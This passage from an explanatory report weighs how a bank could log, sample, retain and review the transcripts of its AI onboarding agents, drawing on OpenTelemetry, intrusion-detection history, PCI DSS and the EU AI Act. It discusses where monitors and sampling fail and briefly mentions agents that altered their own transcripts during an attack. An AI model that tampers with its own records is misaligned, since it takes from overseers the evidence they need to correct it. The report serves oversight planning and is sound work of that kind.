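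Suppliers also use different formats. In *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, a post from December 2025, a user of Vercel's software for building AI applications complained that the software stored messages under its own field names, so other monitoring tools could not extract them without an adapter. If a bank uses several such suppliers, a search in one tool might miss messages that another supplier recorded in full.

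### The cost of storing and reading

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that if the bank logs every model call, reasoning step and tool call, the data becomes impractically expensive to keep and process. A rough estimate suggests they are right about processing but not storage, at least for a medium-sized bank.

Suppose that the bank takes on 5,000 clients a day and uses one run for each. A run has 40 steps of 1,250 tokens, so its transcript contains 50,000 tokens. At about four characters per token and one byte per character, this is 200 kilobytes of text. All the transcripts from one day come to

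5,000 × 200 kilobytes = 1 gigabyte,

and those from six months to about 183 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary laptop.

The stored data may be much larger than this, because OpenTelemetry's field for input messages holds the whole chat history that the model receives at each step. If the bank records this field in full at every step, it stores the text (40 + 1) / 2 = 20.5 times, by the formula for processed tokens given earlier. Each run then takes up 4.1 megabytes, and six months of runs take up about 3,750 gigabytes.

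The table gives the monthly cost of several ways to store or read the runs. The prices are assumed round numbers, and the reading speed is the 19,000 tokens an hour used earlier.

| What the bank does | Assumed price | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| Stores six months of transcripts, each text once | $0.025 per gigabyte per month | $5 |
| Stores the same runs with the history repeated | $0.025 per gigabyte per month | $94 |
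| Sends the repeated version to a searchable monitoring service | $2 per gigabyte received | $1,230 |
| Has a model read every transcript once | $1 per million tokens | $7,500 |
| Has people read 1 per cent of the transcripts | $40 per hour | $158,000 |
| Has people read every transcript | $40 per hour | $15.8 million |

Even if storage cost ten times as much, it would be a minor expense compared with reading the logs. Using a stronger model at five times the assumed price, with several passes over the logs, would still cost far less than paying human reviewers. The estimate leaves out the engineers who maintain the system and the staff who check the model's results, and either group could easily cost more than the model.

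Companies can also reduce the computation that automated reading requires. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic cut the extra computation for one set of safety classifiers from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier one only on suspicious cases. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the classifiers look for forbidden content in a model's output, which is simpler than finding one wrong digit in a credit check.

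### Sampling before storage

Operators of busy websites often store only some of their traces, a practice called sampling. Uptrace's *OpenTelemetry Sampling* explains that OpenTelemetry's software keeps every trace by default. With all the default settings, the bank would therefore have a trace of every run, but the traces would not include any of the text.

OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes two main methods. In head sampling, the software decides whether to keep a trace as early as possible, usually at the start of a run. It might keep 5 per cent of traces, chosen by a calculation on their identification numbers. This is simple and takes little computing, but the decision cannot take into account what happens later in the run. In tail sampling, the software collects a trace's spans before deciding, so it can keep every trace that contains an error, took unusually long or came from a newly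 installed service. The company has to hold all the data until then, which in a large system can require dozens or hundreds of computers.

According to OpenTelemetry, 1 per cent of traces or fewer can represent the rest very accurately in busy systems. A 1 per cent sample is enough to estimate an average response time, but it would have a 99 per cent chance of leaving out Keller's trace. Sampling before storage is also riskier than reading a sample of stored transcripts, because nobody can go back to a discarded run. If Anthropic had kept only a random 1 per cent of its evaluation runs, it would probably have discarded all six affected runs.

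Tail sampling might not keep Keller's trace either. Her run contained no error message and took no longer than usual, so rules based on errors and delays would not flag it. A rule that compared the two birth dates would find the mistake, but someone would have to think of it beforehand, and the bank would have to record the text.

Tail sampling can also fail because agents work slowly. By default, one widely used tool waits 30 seconds after the first span before deciding whether to keep a trace, according to Grafana's *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling*. Most requests to a website are over by then, but an onboarding run might take 20 minutes. Netenrich's *Tail Sampling* explains that any later spans inherit the decision, so a run that looked normal at the start could lose its record of an error in the twelfth minute.

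The bank can set a longer wait, but the tool then needs more memory. The number of traces it holds is roughly the number that arrive per hour times the waiting time in hours. If the 5,000 runs start evenly over a ten-hour day, a wait of 30 minutes means

500 × 0.5 = 250 traces,

or about 1 gigabyte at 4.1 megabytes each. This happens to match an example in MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability*, where 50,000 website traces of 20 kilobytes each also need about 1 gigabyte. Settings designed for websites are therefore unsuitable for agents, but better ones need not be expensive.

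The bank probably has no reason to sample its traces. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at about 1,000 traces a second or more and advises against it for systems that produce tens of small traces a second. The bank averages one trace every 17 seconds. Its traces are much larger than a website's, but the total of 20.5 gigabytes a day is still manageable.

MLflow, a project that develops tracing software for agents, argues against recording only a sample of agent runs. The same prompt rarely produces the same output twice, so the trace may be the only evidence of why an agent acted as it did. MLflow has an interest in companies recording more, but the argument is sound. Srikumar and Nguyen instead advise companies to log what is meaningful rather than every reasoning step and tool call, and to monitor high-risk agents more closely than low-risk ones, such as an agent that summarises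 meetings. They compare this selective approach to network security, where companies learned to record perhaps one data packet in 1,000.

Packets are a poor comparison for credit decisions because each applicant's case matters separately. The advice also conflicts with their own argument that monitoring catches failures nobody predicted. A company that decides in advance which steps are meaningful has to predict where failures will occur. Their advice to match monitoring to risk is more convincing if the bank uses risk to decide which logs to read, since reading is expensive, and stores high-risk runs in full. Privacy is a better reason than cost to record less.

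Even a bank that keeps only a sample of its traces may keep text from the others by accident. OpenTelemetry recommends running the function that sends text to a separate store whether or not the software keeps the trace. The text of Keller's run could then remain in that store after the bank has discarded the trace that refers to it. Someone would have to search the store for her name to find it.

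### What the bank deletes

Suppose the bank stores everything but deletes it after six months. If Keller learns of the mistake eight months later, when another lender asks why her own bank refused her, the transcript will be gone. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 incident about seven months after it happened, so under the same rule the records would already have been deleted.

Different parts of a record may also expire at different times. If the bank keeps traces for a year but deletes the text after 30 days for privacy reasons, most of its traces will refer to deleted files. If it keeps the text longer, it holds many copies of passports and income records that someone could steal. Data protection law also requires it to delete personal data it no longer needs. The bank could compromise by keeping full copies of refused applications and disputed cases longer than the rest, but this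 helps only if it knows which cases those are.

A written retention policy does not guarantee that the logs exist. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, reports that most medium-sized companies have such policies but often cannot prove that they cover a particular AI system or that anybody knows how to retrieve its logs. The bank could test its own policy by asking staff to produce the complete transcript for a client from five months ago.

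### How computer security met the same problem

Security specialists had more logs than they could read long before AI agents existed. In 1980, James P. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* for a US government customer whose mainframes recorded who had used which files. He proposed programs that would compare each user's activity with that user's normal range and give security officers a short report of the exceptions. He also warned of the "clandestine user", who gains enough control of a computer to avoid leaving a record. The agents that altered their own transcripts during the Hugging Face attack tried something similar.

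Dorothy Denning turned this approach into a general model in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). She assumed that someone who exploits a weakness in a system will use it in an abnormal way. Each entry in her audit log has six fields: who acted, what they did, what they did it to, any error, the resources used and the time. From these, the system builds a statistical profile of normal behaviour. In one version, it calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a quantity, such as the number of files a user opens in an hour, and raises an alert when a new value *x* satisfies

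|*x* − μ| > *d*σ,

where *d* sets how far from normal the value has to be. A result called Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the share of values outside this range is at most 1/*d*², whatever the shape of the distribution. For *d* = 4, that is 6.25 per cent.

If the bank applied this rule to the number of tool calls in each run, the guarantee would allow up to 312 alerts a day from 5,000 runs. If those numbers followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), the bank would get only about one alert every three days. The workload therefore depends heavily on how much the agents' ordinary behaviour varies, and it may vary a great deal when their customers range from students to family businesses.

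Denning's six fields are close to what an OpenTelemetry trace contains by default, so her method works on agent traces even without the text. It could catch an agent that suddenly fetched 400 credit histories. But Keller's run had the usual number of calls to the usual tools, and only the content was wrong.

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the card companies set up, requires companies that handle payment cards to review the logs of their most sensitive systems at least once a day. Version 4, published in 2022, also requires automated tools for these reviews, a rule that became mandatory on March 31, 2025. Companies must follow up on the anomalies they find and keep the logs for at least a year, with the latest three months immediately available. The standard does not require anyone to read every line, but an auditor can check whether the reviews happen on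 schedule.

### Too many alerts

Security teams that automated their review get more alerts than people can investigate. Srikumar and Nguyen write that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71 per cent of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. The burnout figure comes from another source and is weak evidence about alerts, because night shifts or understaffing may also cause burnout.

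*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports on a survey and a set of interviews, each with about 20 security practitioners. The practitioners attributed most false alarms to legitimate activity that the software flagged as suspicious, such as an administrator doing unusual maintenance. These alerts take a long time to dismiss because the analyst has to find out who did the work and why. The sample is small, and the 99% in the title is not a measured rate for the whole industry, but the base-rate calculations for OpenAI's monitor show the same problem.

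Alerts about onboarding agents may take even longer. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that a reviewer may have to decide whether an agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory, which requires knowledge of lending as well as skill at sorting alerts. If a monitor flags 2 per cent of the bank's 5,000 daily runs and each flagged run takes 15 minutes to review, the bank needs 25 hours of expert time a day, or about three people. At 10 per cent, it needs about 16 people.

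Some discrimination cannot be recognised in a single transcript. An agent might give an acceptable reason each time it refuses an applicant, yet refuse people with foreign surnames twice as often as others with the same income. A reviewer who carefully works through all 100 alerts a day could approve every one of these refusals. To discover the pattern, the bank has to compare many decisions, much as Anthropic found coordinated accounts by grouping conversations.

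### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, which include some used in fields such as employment, education and credit. A system that assesses a person's creditworthiness is generally high-risk. The bank's agents would probably be high-risk if they assessed Keller's creditworthiness, but they might not be if they only confirmed her identity or looked for fraud.

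The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, while a deployer uses the system. A bank that builds its own agent may be both a provider and a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and let the provider and deployer monitor the system. The article sets minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by biometric features such as their faces, and it does not mention chains of thought or full transcripts. A default OpenTelemetry trace might contain too little detail to reveal the risk in a case like Keller's, but the article gives no exact test. For privacy reasons, the software company Flux Point Studios recommends interpreting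 the article cautiously and logging only what the stated purposes require.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to monitor the system, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

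Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep logs under their control for at least six months. Records held only by the credit agency may therefore fall outside the bank's duty. The May 2026 version of the European Commission's *Article 26* adds that the period must suit the system's purpose, so six months may be too short for credit decisions. Other laws can also change the period. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system according to its instructions for use. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance meet the monitoring duty by following those rules, and keep the logs with their other regulatory records.

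None of these articles requires a person to read the logs. Article 14 comes closest, generally requiring two people to confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, but they have to check the match rather than the log. A provider could create a duty indirectly, because deployers have to follow its instructions, and these could require staff to read a sample of transcripts every week.

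| | PCI DSS, version 4 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| How often to review logs | At least daily for the most sensitive systems | No set interval |
| Automated review | Required for the daily reviews | Neither required nor forbidden |
| Minimum retention | 12 months | Six months |
| What people must do | Follow up on anomalies | Oversee the system and be able to intervene |

These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the National Law Review reports that the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. In *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*, the law firm Cuatrecasas gives a date of August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, and adds that a grace period applies to some systems already on the market.

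### Two readings of effective oversight

The Act leaves open what people have to do for their oversight to be effective. On a strict reading, a person has to examine the records of what the system did, or at least a meaningful share of them. Article 14 supports this reading by referring to people who understand the system, interpret its output correctly and can decide "in any particular situation" to disregard it. A supervisor who sees only a green status light on a dashboard cannot do any of this for Keller.

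On a looser reading of the Act, a person may supervise automated checks and step in when the checks raise an alarm. The Act requires measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and does not prohibit software that helps with the work. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide, emphasises that Article 14 is about how the system is designed. On this view, a bank cannot comply simply by writing a procedure for checking the output, because the system has to make the check possible. IAPP describes the evidence a deployer should have, including a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and a route for passing on serious cases, which fits a system of alerts better than one of constant reading.

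The looser reading also has a weakness, because people may come to trust the monitor as uncritically as they trusted the agent. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the more accurate a system is, the more its users trust it and the fewer of its failures they notice. Article 14 does name automation bias, although the post claims that it does not acknowledge such problems. But the article requires only that people remain aware of the tendency, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that awareness is not enough.

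The looser reading is still more plausible for a large fleet. At 50,000 tokens a transcript, applying the strict reading to every run would require about 1,600 full-time readers at this one bank, and legislators who intended that would surely have written it into the law. But oversight can hardly be effective if nobody knows what the automated checks miss. The bank would need people who read some runs that raised no alert, including a random sample, and who have the authority to change the checks or stop the agents. Reading fifty runs a day would take about 130 staff hours daily at normal reading speed, so the bank might start with five. VDE, a German technology association, expected the European Commission to publish guidelines in 2026 on some of the deployers' duties, which could clarify whether such a sample is necessary and how large it should be.
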